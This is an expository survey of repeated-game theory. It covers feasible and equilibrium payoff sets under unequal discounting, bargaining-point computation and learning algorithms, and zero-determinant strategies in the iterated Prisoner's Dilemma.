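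The example game still allows some trade. After three rounds of (D,C), the players can use a public lottery in each round that picks (C,D) with probability 13/17 and (D,C) otherwise. Player 1 then expects 0.5 per round, which is just enough to make a payoff of 0.1 acceptable when the lottery picks (C,D), since 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. The whole plan gives payoffs of about (1.64, 1.00). In the hull, player 2 gets at most 0.17 when player 1 gets 1.64.

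If player 2's discount factor is 0.99 instead, the same plan gives about (1.64, 1.34), which is better for both players than the efficient plan that failed at 0.9.

Dasgupta and Ghosh show which payoffs no equilibrium can reach, whatever the discount factors. If player 2 is more patient, we can recalculate player 1's payoff with player 2's discount factor. The result is a weighted average of player 1's payoffs from each date onwards under player 1's own discount factor. Those payoffs are all at least 0.3 in equilibrium, so the average is too. Both players' payoffs now use the same weights, so together they must lie in the hull, where player 2 gets at most 1.588 if player 1 gets at least 0.3. This limit applies to player 2's actual payoff, which the recalculation doesn't change. If player 1 is more patient, the same argument limits player 1 to 1.517.

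The players can therefore reach (1.6, 1.6) with suitable discount factors, but never in equilibrium. In two-player games, equilibria with suitable discount factors can reach every point in the interior of the region these limits allow.

With three or more players, the limits on equilibrium payoffs depend on the players' order of patience. In one of Dasgupta and Ghosh's games, each of three players chooses "right" or "wrong". If exactly one chooses right, that player gets 2 and the others get −0.5 each. Otherwise everyone gets 0. In equilibrium the least patient player can get at most 2, the next at most 1.5 and the most patient at most 1. The payoffs (1.9, 1.4, 0.9) are therefore possible for only one order of patience, and (0.5, 1.7, 1.9) are not possible for any.

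Different discount factors can also make possible some punishments that a common discount factor rules out. In Fudenberg and Maskin's three-player game, the players have identical payoffs, so with a common discount factor the punishers can't be rewarded without also rewarding the player they punished. But players with different discount factors value the timing of payoffs differently. According to Sugaya, Guéron and colleagues used this difference in 2011 to prove a folk theorem for that game.

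### Trading without a public signal

Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, showed that Lehrer and Pauzner's players need the public signal, which Lehrer and Pauzner had thought unnecessary. In Salonen and Vartiainen's model, a patient and an impatient player share an endless series of prizes, one per round, according to a fixed sequence. This is the same as the game with A and B when the players always match.

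The achievable set has two halves, one for each winner of the first round. When δ₁ = 0.5, the only payoff player 1 can get in both halves is 0.5, by winning either the first round alone or every round but the first. If δ₂ is also 0.5, both sequences give (0.5, 0.5), and the halves meet at this point. If δ₂ = 0.9, player 2 gets 0.9 when player 1 wins only the first round and 0.1 when player 1 wins every round but the first, so the halves do not touch. The rest of the game has the same structure, so each half splits again, and so on for ever. The set is therefore totally disconnected, meaning that no two of its points belong to the same unbroken piece. Salonen and Vartiainen prove that this remains true for some higher values of δ₁, but leave open exactly when it stops being true.

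The frontier is irregular too. The patient player can get any payoff between 0 and 1 in some efficient sequence, but the impatient player's payoff, as a function of the patient player's, is not continuous on any interval. Moving a late prize from the impatient player to the patient one lowers the impatient player's payoff by almost nothing compared with the patient player's gain. A smooth frontier would therefore have to be flat, which is impossible because an efficient frontier always slopes down.

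Without a signal, even some payoffs inside the hull can be out of reach. Dasgupta and Ghosh construct such cases for the game with A and B, and the discount factors 0.5 and 0.9 give an example. A lottery easily reaches the target (0.04, 0.95), but no fixed sequence does. Each of the first five rounds has a weight of more than 0.05 for player 2, who therefore has to win all of them. The remaining rounds have a combined weight of only 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, for player 1, which is less than the required 0.04.

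Whatever minimum we set for the players' discount factors, some unequal pair above it leaves such a gap near the edge of the hull. But each target strictly inside the part of the hull above the security levels has a threshold that does not depend on the players' relative patience. If every player's discount factor is above that threshold, the target is a perfect equilibrium payoff without a public signal.

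### Players of different ages

Even players with the same discount factor can trade payoffs over time if they are at different stages of life. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* studies plans that treat every generation alike in games where a new player replaces an old one every T rounds. With two player roles, each person is young for T rounds and old for the next T. The achievable set depends on δ and T only through the effective discount factor Δ = δᵀ.

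The paper's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives 1 each, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 2 and a lone cooperator −1. Suppose the old always cooperate and the young always defect. Everybody then gets 2 when young and −1 when old, for a lifetime average of

(2 − Δ)/(1 + Δ).

This is more than 1, the payoff from steady cooperation, if Δ is below 1/2. With Δ = 1/3, each player gets 1.25, although no joint action gives the two players more than 2 in total. Unlike in Lehrer and Pauzner's trades, nobody stays on the losing side for ever. The plan is feasible but not an equilibrium, because an old player has no future payoffs to lose and would get 0 instead of −1 by defecting.

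As Δ rises to 1, the two stages of life become equally important and the achievable set shrinks to the hull. As Δ falls to 0, the set grows to fill the box. The set is therefore smaller when players are more patient and larger when they live longer. The result depends on treating generations alike. If the stage payoffs are (1, 0) in the first two rounds and (0, 1) afterwards, the first full generation of player 2 gets δ/(1+δ), and less patient players cannot reproduce the same list of lifetime payoffs.

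### Patience that depends on the last round

*Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility* (Kochov and Song, 2023) shows that players can gain from trade even if they start out identical. In its model, a player's discount factor depends on the current joint action. The value of a payoff stream is the current payoff plus this discount factor times the value of the rest of the stream.

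For instance, suppose that in each round one of two players wins, and that both players have a discount factor of 0.5 after winning and 0.9 after losing. A win pays 0.5 and a loss 0, so winning for ever is worth 0.5/(1−0.5) = 1 and losing for ever is worth 0. If the players toss one coin at the start to choose a permanent winner, each expects 0.5. If they toss a coin in every round, the value v satisfies

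v = ½(0.5 + 0.5v) + ½(0.9v),

so v is 5/6, or about 0.833. Alternating is better still. It is worth about 0.909 to the player who wins first and 0.818 to the other, and no coin tossed in every round, fair or biased, gives both players as much. With ordinary discounting and a common δ, tossing once and tossing in every round have the same expected payoff.

The conclusion reverses if winning makes players more patient. With a discount factor of 0.9 after a win and 0.5 after a loss, a win must pay 0.1 for permanent winning to be worth 1. Tossing a coin every round is then worth only 1/6 to each player, so the single toss is better. But the loser of a single toss gets nothing forever and may refuse to continue. Kochov and Song prove that in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma with preferences of this kind, steady mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome that a perfect equilibrium can sustain.

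### Betting on different beliefs

Players can also expect different action frequencies because they disagree about probabilities. Suppose player 1 thinks a public event has probability 0.9 and player 2 thinks it has probability 0.1. If they agree to play (A,A) when the event happens and (B,B) when it does not, each expects a payoff of 0.9. Their expected payoffs sum to 1.8, while payoffs in the hull sum to at most 1.

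Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study this for an agent, such as a robot or a company, that acts for two people with different beliefs. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green, but neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, while an even split gives each 20.

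A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities once it sees the cake cannot do this. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it always splits the cake, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same person. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 it is indifferent between two divisions, but none of its choices gives both people 27. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy must instead maximise

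w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁ + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂

at each step, where w₁ and w₂ are the initial weights, Pᵢ(observations) is the probability that person i's prior gave to what the agent has seen so far, and Eᵢ is person i's own expectation of their utility. The person whose beliefs predicted the observations better gains influence. When the cake is red, equal initial weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. If the two share the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights stay fixed, as in an earlier theorem by John Harsanyi.

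Unequal discounting shifts the weights in the same way, but always towards the more patient player. With different beliefs, the direction depends on what happens. Suppose the players watch a coin toss before each round. Player 1 is certain that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and player 2 is certain that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. With equal initial weights and a common discount factor, they should choose (A,A) when there have been more heads than tails so far and (B,B) when there have been fewer. Each player expects to win the first round with probability 0.6, the third with probability 0.648 and the 101st with probability 0.98. Very patient players therefore both expect to get almost everything.

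If two players hold different beliefs about a coin, at least one of them is wrong. An outside observer with any single belief about the coin would calculate expected payoffs inside the hull, because the players give the rounds the same weights. But when a patient player trades with an impatient one, both value the same known stream of payoffs, so neither has to be mistaken.

Critch and Russell assume that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree, since otherwise one might change their beliefs on learning that the other is eager to bet. They also note that the losing side must still be willing to uphold the contract after the agent settles the bets. In the coin example the loser eventually gets almost nothing, as the impatient player does in Lehrer and Pauzner's trades.

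## Computing and learning a chosen point of the hull, from 2003

If all players weight the rounds in the same way, every strategy's payoffs are an average of the entries in the payoff table. So the hull theorem reduces the search for a good long-run plan from infinitely many strategies to a geometric problem on a finite set of points. Two players with 100 actions each only have to examine 10,000 points in the plane, however long the game lasts.

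### Two players

*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005), first presented in an earlier version at a 2003 conference, uses the basic folk theorem to find equilibria in polynomial time. The theorem applies because the players care about long-run average payoffs, so any point of the hull that gives both players at least their security levels is an equilibrium payoff. The algorithm therefore has to find the two security levels and one point of the hull that meets both.

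Each security level is the optimal value of a linear program. To limit player 1's payoff, player 2 chooses action probabilities that minimise a number v, subject to each of player 1's actions earning at most v on average against them. This program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Finding a suitable point of the hull is another linear program, whose unknowns are the weights on the joint actions.

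Finding a Nash equilibrium is easier when a game is repeated. When Littman and Stone wrote, it was an open question whether a fast algorithm could find one in a two-player game played once. Researchers have since proved that problem complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that includes discrete versions of finding a fixed point and for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. In a single play, every action a player uses must be a best response, but in a repeated game a player can also use other actions, because the threat of later punishment can deter a switch to a better response.

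The plan must also be short enough to write down. If the payoffs have ten decimal digits, the weights may have a common denominator in the billions, and the players may need a cycle of that many rounds. They can still write the plan briefly by recording how many times to repeat each joint action, and follow it by keeping count.

### The egalitarian point

The folk theorem leaves a region of points to choose from. One way to choose is the egalitarian bargaining solution, which Ehud Kalai analysed in 1977. It maximises the smaller of the two players' advantages, where a player's advantage is their payoff minus their security level. If several points tie, it selects the one where the other player's advantage is largest.

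Two players need at most two joint actions to reach the egalitarian point. From any point strictly inside their hull, they can move a little up and to the right without leaving it, which increases both advantages, so the egalitarian point lies on the boundary. Every boundary point is on an edge and is a weighted average of that edge's two ends. With N players, the same argument puts the egalitarian point on a face with at most N−1 dimensions, so N joint actions are enough.

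The players can therefore try every pair of joint actions. Suppose a gives the advantages (x, y) and a′ gives (x′, y′), and that a different player is ahead in each. Tossou and colleagues show that the best weight on a is

w = (y′ − x′) / [(x − x′) + (y′ − y)],

which makes the two advantages equal. If the same player is behind in both joint actions, mixing them does not help, and the pair's best option is whichever one is better for that player.

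In the example game, the advantages are (−0.2, 1.5) at (C,D) and (1.5, −0.3) at (D,C), and the formula gives weights of 18/35 and 17/35. Because both security levels are 0.3, this lottery also equalises the players' payoffs on the long edge, at about 0.926 each, so each advantage is about 0.626. No other pair gets above 0.5, the value of (C,C) alone.

The egalitarian solution depends on the units of the players' payoffs. If we double all of player 2's payoffs in the example game, the weight on (C,D) falls from 0.51 to 0.40, and player 1 gets 1.13 instead of 0.93. Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the advantages, gives about (0.908, 0.944) in the original units and selects the same lottery after any rescaling. However, *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that under the egalitarian solution all players should benefit from any expansion of their opportunities,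 which Nash's solution does not guarantee.

Solving a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, also gives the egalitarian advantage. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025) uses this idea to divide resources among agents. One side chooses an allocation, and the other chooses the agent whose reward counts. In the example game, one side would choose a joint action and the other would choose the player whose advantage counts. The second side's best strategy is to pick player 1 with probability 18/35. The expected advantage is then 0.626 at both (C,D) and (D,C) and lower at the other two joint actions, so no lottery can give both players more than 0.626.

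### Stochastic games

When the state changes, listing the points is no longer practical, because any deterministic stationary policy may give a corner of the hull and the number of such policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, therefore find only the corners they need.

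In their model, each round is a stochastic game that starts from the same state and ends with a fixed probability after every step. The players care about their average payoff per round. They can reach any average of two policies' payoffs by alternating between the policies from round to round. A state they cannot leave affects only the current round, because the next one starts over.

Any weighted sum of the two players' payoffs turns the game into an ordinary decision problem with one objective. The algorithm solves a series of these problems:

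1. It finds the best point for player 2, called L, and the best point for player 1, called R. If one of them already leaves its favoured player with no more advantage than the other, that point is the solution.
2. Otherwise, it finds the weights that give L and R the same score and solves the decision problem for those weights.
3. If nothing scores higher than L and R, the segment between them is an edge of the hull, and the egalitarian point is where the two advantages on it are equal.
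4. If some point P scores higher, P replaces L or R, whichever is on the same side of the line of equal advantages, and the search returns to step 2.

In the example game, L is (0.1, 1.8) and R is (1.8, 0), and the weights are 18/35 for player 1 and 17/35 for player 2. No joint action scores higher, so the search ends after one step. In Osborne's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, L is (0, 4) and R is (4, 0), and both score 2 with equal weights. Mutual cooperation, at (3, 3), scores 3 and replaces one of them. The next step finds nothing better, so the search stops at (3, 3).

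The search is fast because the undiscovered part of the hull always lies in a shrinking triangle. At the start, the triangle's sides are the segment from L to R, a horizontal line through L and a vertical line through R. The algorithm then finds P, and no point of the hull can lie beyond the line through P parallel to LR. Munoz de Cote and Littman prove that each step at least halves the triangle's area. The area actually falls at least fourfold, because if the new line cuts the old triangle at a fraction k of its height, the new triangle has at most k(1−k) ≤ 1/4 of the old area.

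The angle opposite LR starts at 90 degrees and only widens, so LR remains the longest side. The triangle's height above LR is therefore at most the square root of twice the area, which limits how much the egalitarian point on LR can fall short of the true one. With a first triangle of area 10,000, their bound for payoffs of up to 100, reducing the error to at most 0.01 takes 28 steps if the area halves each time and 14 if it falls fourfold. They also approximate the security levels in polynomial time, so the whole computation is polynomial.

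### Three or more players

The hull stays easy to work with when there are more players. Given the payoff table, a linear program decides whether a payoff vector is in the hull and, if so, finds a lottery that achieves it. The computational difficulty comes from the players' incentives, as *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved.

They first show that a third player's security level is NP-hard to compute, even approximately. Their proof uses a game on a network of n nodes. Players 1 and 2 each choose a node and one of three colours. Player 3 picks one of them and guesses that player's node. Player 3 gets 1 if the guess is right, or if the other two give the same node different colours or two linked nodes the same colour, and 0 otherwise.

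If three colours are enough to colour the network without a clash, players 1 and 2 can hold player 3 to exactly 1/n by picking nodes at random and always using the colours of a valid colouring. If no valid colouring exists, player 3 can always get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). An accurate calculation of the security level would therefore show whether a network has a valid three-colouring, and deciding that is a standard NP-hard problem.

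This does not rule out finding an equilibrium without knowing the security levels. To cover that case, Borgs and colleagues take any two-player game G and add a third player, the "kibitzer", who names one of the original players and an alternative action for them. The kibitzer receives whatever the named player would have gained in G by switching to that action. The named player loses the same amount, and the other player gets nothing.

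All payoffs add up to zero and every player can guarantee 0, so every equilibrium of the repeated game gives 0 to everyone. This point is easy to reach, since the kibitzer can always name the action that a player is already taking, and all the difficulty is in finding strategies that nobody wants to abandon. Unless the two players choose a Nash equilibrium of G, the kibitzer could name a better action and get a positive payoff. They must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of G in every round that can occur in an equilibrium of the repeated game, so finding an equilibrium of the three-player repeated game is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game played once.

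The difficulty depends on the punishers randomising separately. Andersen and Conitzer (2013), in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that linear programming works again if the punishers can correlate their actions, since they then act like a single opponent. The punishers have to hide the correlation from the punished player, who would otherwise respond to it. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, find approximate equilibria in polynomial time, assuming that public-key encryption exists and that players have limited computing power but can remember their own past calculations. Encryption lets the punishers agree on a shared source of randomness while the third player listens.

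*On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2010) gives an efficient way to approximate equilibria for any number of players when they take turns instead of moving simultaneously.

Hardness results concern the worst case, and many games are much easier. In Andersen and Conitzer's algorithm, each punisher mixes evenly over k randomly chosen actions instead of looking for the harshest punishment. The algorithm then looks for a joint action that gives every player at least what they would get when punished. Suppose three players have 100 actions each and all payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1. With k = 10, their bounds imply a probability of about 99.9 percent that no player can get more than 0.75 when punished. About one in 64 joint actions gives all three players more than 0.75, so checking 400 of them almost always finds one. In total, the algorithm reads only about 1 percent of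 the payoff table. It generally fails in zero-sum games, where players gain nothing by cooperating and each must get exactly the value of the game.

### Learning the point from random rewards

In the setting of Tossou and colleagues, two players do not know the payoff table and have to learn it from random rewards between 0 and 1. Both see all actions and rewards and run the same algorithm. Each player's regret after T rounds is T times their egalitarian payoff minus the total reward they have received. The goal is to keep the larger of the two regrets small.

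The algorithm keeps an average of the observed rewards for each joint action. If the players have chosen a joint action N times, its true mean lies, with high probability, within

√(2 ln(1/δₖ) / N)

of the average, where δₖ is a small error probability, unrelated to the discount factor. Four times as many observations make this interval half as wide.

The players then compute the egalitarian solution of an optimistic game, in which every reward is set to the top of its interval. If a joint action looks good only because they have rarely tried it, they try it and its interval shrinks. A higher security level reduces a player's advantage, so the algorithm uses low estimates of the security levels. It finds each player's best defensive lottery in the optimistic game, then values that lottery with every reward at the bottom of its interval. The result is never above the true security level, so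 the players never underestimate their advantages.

They follow the resulting policy until the number of times they have chosen some joint action has doubled, and then recompute it. With four joint actions, they recompute it at most 83 times in a million rounds. Between updates, they choose joint actions so that each one's share of the rounds matches its weight in the policy, as in the schedules that replace a lottery. The printed pseudocode has an error in this rule. As written, it picks the joint action whose share is already closest to its target, which would select joint actions that the policy never uses.

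The players depart from the optimistic policy to play a poorly known joint action if it makes a security level or the egalitarian payoff too uncertain. They also depart from it when one player could gain a lot while the other would lose almost nothing.

With high probability, the regret is at most of order (ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3), so the average loss per round tends to zero. The bound becomes useful only after many rounds. With four joint actions, its leading term, 12(4 ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3), allows an average loss of 0.46 per round after a million rounds and 0.05 after a billion. The actual loss may be much smaller.

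### Why small errors are expensive

Tossou and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order T^(2/3) in some game. The usual rate for single-player learning problems is √T. After a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, ignoring constants.

In their example, one joint action gives (1/2, 1) and all others give (1/2, 1/2), except that with probability 1/2, one of those other joint actions, unknown to the players, gives both of them 1/2 + ε. If each player has at least three actions, both players' security levels are exactly 1/2.

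Without the bonus, player 1's advantage is 0 at every point of the hull, so the tie-break applies and the egalitarian solution is (1/2, 1). With the bonus, player 1 can have a positive advantage, and the smaller of the two players' advantages is largest at (1/2 + ε, 1/2 + ε). The bonus changes the hull from a vertical segment into a very thin triangle, and the solution moves from the top of the segment to the right-hand corner of the triangle. When ε = 0.01, the bonus raises player 1's payoff by 0.01 and lowers player 2's by 0.49.

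The players need about 1/ε² trials of a joint action to detect a bonus of size ε. If there is no bonus, player 2 loses half a point in each trial, for a total on the order of 1/ε². If there is a bonus and they don't look for it, player 1 loses ε per round, or εT over T rounds. The two losses are equal when ε = T^(−1/3), and both are then on the order of T^(2/3). With a single player, each trial of an action that is worse by ε loses only ε, so the total loss from searching is on the order of 1/ε. This equals εT when ε = T^(−1/2), which gives a loss on the order of √T.

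The algorithm handles such games with a tolerance that shrinks as play continues. The players may choose a joint action if it gives one player more than their egalitarian payoff and leaves the other below theirs by no more than the tolerance. In the example, they can keep playing (1/2, 1) while the possible bonus is too small to matter. With four joint actions, the tolerance is about 0.08 after a million rounds.

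Tossou and colleagues ask whether players can also learn Nash's bargaining solution with regret that grows more slowly than T. That solution also jumps in this example, though only half as far. It maximises the product of the players' advantages, which gives player 2 exactly 3/4 when the bonus exists, however small it is, and 1 when it doesn't.

### Other targets and other learners

Some related problems are easier because they score the outcome with a single number. *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (2022) studies a lottery over options that affect several agents and scores it by the product of their expected rewards. If the score in the lower-bound game were the smaller of the two payoffs, a bonus of ε would change the best score by only ε, and looking for the bonus would not lower the score, since every joint action scores at least 1/2.

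*Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023) maximises the expected reward of the worst-off agent, with regret that grows only slightly faster than ln T. But it searches for the best single assignment of agents to options rather than averaging over several. In the example game, the best single joint action for the worse-off player is (C,C), which gives 0.8 instead of 0.926.

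Players who want the largest total payoff also need only one joint action. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025) gives a method for many agents to find it without a central controller. The agents explore for a fixed time and then settle on the joint action that appears best. The probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially with exploration time, so exploring for a time proportional to ln T is enough to keep expected regret of order ln T. In the example game, the agents would settle on (C,D), which gives player 1 only 0.1.

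Players may have an incentive to abandon an algorithm designed for self-play. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) require the learning algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium, so that after polynomial time no player is better off for having switched to a different one. They prove that such algorithms exist for repeated games with perfect observation, including a version that maximises the total payoff. With imperfect observation, they may not exist.

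Foolproof Cooperative Learning, which the 2021 survey describes, extends this approach to games with changing states and unknown dynamics. Each player estimates the value of cooperating, of punishing each opponent, and of deviating while the others cooperate. Cooperating means maximizing the sum of all players' rewards. In a symmetric game, this leads to the egalitarian point because the players can swap roles and split the largest total evenly, but it may not do so in an asymmetric game like the running example.

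Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, start from learners that do not aim for any particular point. Most such learners minimise external regret, which compares their results with those of the best fixed action against the moves the others actually made, ignoring how the others would have responded. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, these learners end up defecting and get 0.2 each, while two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 each.

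Liu and colleagues instead measure regret by comparing a player's results with what another strategy would have earned if the opponents had reacted to it. By this measure, tit-for-tat against itself has low regret. But no algorithm can keep this regret low in general without limits on how much players' behaviour depends on the distant past and on how much the comparison strategy changes over time. When all players minimise this regret or a simplified version of it, they can learn certain perfect equilibria of the repeated game. In experiments with games such as the Stag Hunt, they reached more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs.

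One of their algorithms treats recent history as the state of a game and optimises the frequencies of states and joint actions, which makes the problem convex. These frequencies must be consistent with how the state changes. Because the learner controls only one player, they must also agree with the opponents' strategies, which the learner sees only after acting. The algorithm therefore allows small violations of these constraints and limits how much they can add to the regret.

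## What stays reachable when one player's strategy is fixed, from 2012

If player 1 commits to a strategy, the players can reach only part of the hull. Suppose player 1 plays tit-for-tat in the running example, repeating player 2's last action. The numbers of (C,D) and (D,C) rounds then never differ by more than one, so in the long run player 2 can only mix (C,C), (D,D) and an even alternation between (C,D) and (D,C). The reachable payoffs form a thin triangle with corners (0.8, 0.8), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.95, 0.9), which has about 1 percent of the hull's area. Player 2 does best by alternating.

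### Four states and eleven replies

Tit-for-tat is a memory-one strategy, one that reacts only to the last joint action. A memory-one strategy for player 1 consists of a first move and the probabilities p = (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) of cooperating after (C,C), (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D). For tit-for-tat, p = (1, 0, 1, 0). Player 2 faces a Markov decision process when playing against a memory-one opponent, and its four states are the possible last joint actions.

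Press and Dyson proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) that player 2 gains nothing by remembering more than player 1 does. Player 2 can replace any strategy with fixed probabilities of cooperating after each joint action without changing either player's payoffs, just as fixed probabilities can replace any strategy in discounted games with changing states.

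McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games*, describe the whole reachable region when player 1's four probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. They show that as player 2 raises one of their own four probabilities from 0 to 1, the payoff pair moves along a straight line. Applying this to each probability in turn shows that the region is the convex hull of the payoffs from player 2's 16 deterministic replies, which prescribe C or D after each joint action.

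Eleven of the 16 replies are enough to determine the polygon. Three replies end in permanent defection, because player 2 never cooperates after defecting and sooner or later defects. Another three end in permanent cooperation. Keeping one reply from each group removes four duplicates. The reply "always repeat your own first action" adds nothing, because it gives one of these two outcomes. For each of the remaining 11, McAvoy and Nowak list a game and a strategy for which leaving that reply out would make the polygon too small.

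In one example, the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, and player 1 uses p = (0.7881, 0.8888, 0.4686, 0.0792). Six of the 11 points are corners of the region. Always cooperating gives player 2 about 2.07, and always defecting gives 2.66. The best reply is to defect except after mutual defection, which gives player 2 about 3.64 and player 1 only 0.91. Player 1 usually keeps cooperating after being exploited but rarely cooperates after mutual defection, so player 2 can restart the exploitation at little loss by cooperating once.

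If player 1 reacts only to player 2's last action, even fewer replies matter. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) finds player 2's best payoff by checking three: always cooperate, always defect and alternate. If player 1 instead looks back two rounds, there are 16 states and 65,536 deterministic replies. According to *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025), nobody knows a simple way to find the region of reachable payoffs for strategies in general.

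Player 1 can also shrink the region by reacting to the probability they last used instead of the action it produced. In McAvoy and Nowak's "learning tit-for-tat", player 1 moves their probability of cooperating a fixed fraction of the way towards player 2's last action. If the fraction is 0.1 and the probability starts at 0.5, it falls to about 0.30 after player 2 defects five times, and player 2 must then cooperate four times to bring it back above 0.5. McAvoy and Nowak prove that the region against such a strategy always lies inside the region against the corresponding memory-one strategy.

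### Strategies that force a line

For some choices of p, all 11 points lie on one line and the polygon collapses to a segment. Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies. To see how they work, subtract 1 from the two probabilities that apply after player 1 has cooperated:

p̃ = (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄).

Each entry is the change in player 1's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. After (C,D), for instance, player 1 has just cooperated with certainty and will cooperate again with probability p₂. A strategy is zero-determinant if there are numbers α, β and γ, with α and β not both zero, such that for every joint action a

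p̃(a) = α g₁(a) + β g₂(a) + γ.

Press and Dyson wrote the players' long-run payoffs as ratios of determinants, in which one column depends only on player 1's strategy and another contains the payoffs. If player 1 makes these two columns equal, the determinant is zero, which forces

α u₁ + β u₂ + γ = 0,

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' long-run payoffs.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a shorter proof. Let cₜ be the probability that player 1 cooperates in round t. The expected value of p̃ in round t is cₜ₊₁ − cₜ. By the condition above, it also equals α times player 1's expected payoff in that round, plus β times player 2's, plus γ. When we sum cₜ₊₁ − cₜ over T rounds, everything cancels except the first and last cooperation probabilities, so the total lies between −1 and 1. The average over the T rounds therefore goes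 to zero as T grows. The proof makes no assumption about player 2's strategy.

Press and Dyson's example uses the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 and the strategy p = (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Here p̃ is (−4/26, −13/26, 7/26, 0). For the four joint actions, g₁ − 3g₂ + 2 is −4, −13, 7 and 0, which is exactly 26 times as much. So whatever player 2 does,

u₁ − 1 = 3(u₂ − 1).

Player 1's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff is always three times player 2's. If player 2 always cooperates, player 1 switches from defecting to cooperating with probability 7/26 and switches back with probability 4/26, so player 1 cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. The payoffs are 5 − 2 × 7/11 = 41/11 for player 1 and 3 × 7/11 = 21/11 for player 2, with surpluses of 30/11 and 10/11. If player 2 always defects, both players end up with a payoff of 1. The reachable region is the segment between these two points.

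Press and Dyson called such strategies extortionate. Other zero-determinant strategies fix player 2's payoff, as Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already found in 1997, or are generous, so that player 1 bears most of any loss relative to mutual cooperation. The table gives the payoffs of players 1 and 2 for one strategy of each kind:

| Player 2's reply | Extortionate: (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | Fixes player 2's payoff: (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | Generous: (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) |
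|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 3.73, 1.91 | 3.67, 2 | 3, 3 |
| A fair coin in every round | 2.56, 1.52 | 2.36, 2 | 2.06, 2.69 |
| Always D | 1, 1 | 0.75, 2 | 0.69, 2.23 |

Player 1 can fix player 2's payoff anywhere between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, which are 0.3 and 0.8 in the running example. Player 1 cannot fix their own payoff, because the formulas for doing so give probabilities above 1 or below 0, except in the degenerate strategy of always repeating one's own last action.

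Greed also has a limit. If player 1 demands χ times player 2's surplus, steady cooperation by player 2 gives

u₁ = (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and u₂ = (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ).

As χ grows, player 1's payoff approaches 13/3, but player 2's approaches 1, their security level, and player 2 loses any reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson simulated a player 2 who changes strategy in small steps that raise their own payoff. With χ = 5, all ten runs ended at the highest payoffs the strategy allows, 3.94 for player 1 and 1.59 for player 2. A player 2 who expects player 1 to respond to resistance can instead refuse to cooperate until player 1 lowers χ. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

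### Without limits, and with discounting

The equation for u₁ and u₂ assumes that the running averages converge, but player 2 can prevent that. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) shows that player 1 still keeps control, because the sum in the proof is bounded for every T. In Press and Dyson's example, the expected total of g₁ − 3g₂ + 2 stays within 26 of zero, so after 1,000 rounds the expected average per round is within 0.026 of zero.

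In Ueda's example, player 2 alternates between stretches of cooperation and defection, and each stretch triples the number of rounds played so far. Against tit-for-tat with the same payoffs, both players' running averages swing forever between about 1.5 and 2.5, but they swing together, and the players' expected totals never differ by more than 5.

With discounting, early rounds weigh more, so the changes no longer cancel in the same way and tit-for-tat no longer guarantees equal payoffs. With δ = 0.9, a player who always defects against it gets 1.4, while the tit-for-tat player gets 0.9. Dimou and McAvoy prove that no strategy can enforce equal payoffs in this game for any δ below 1.

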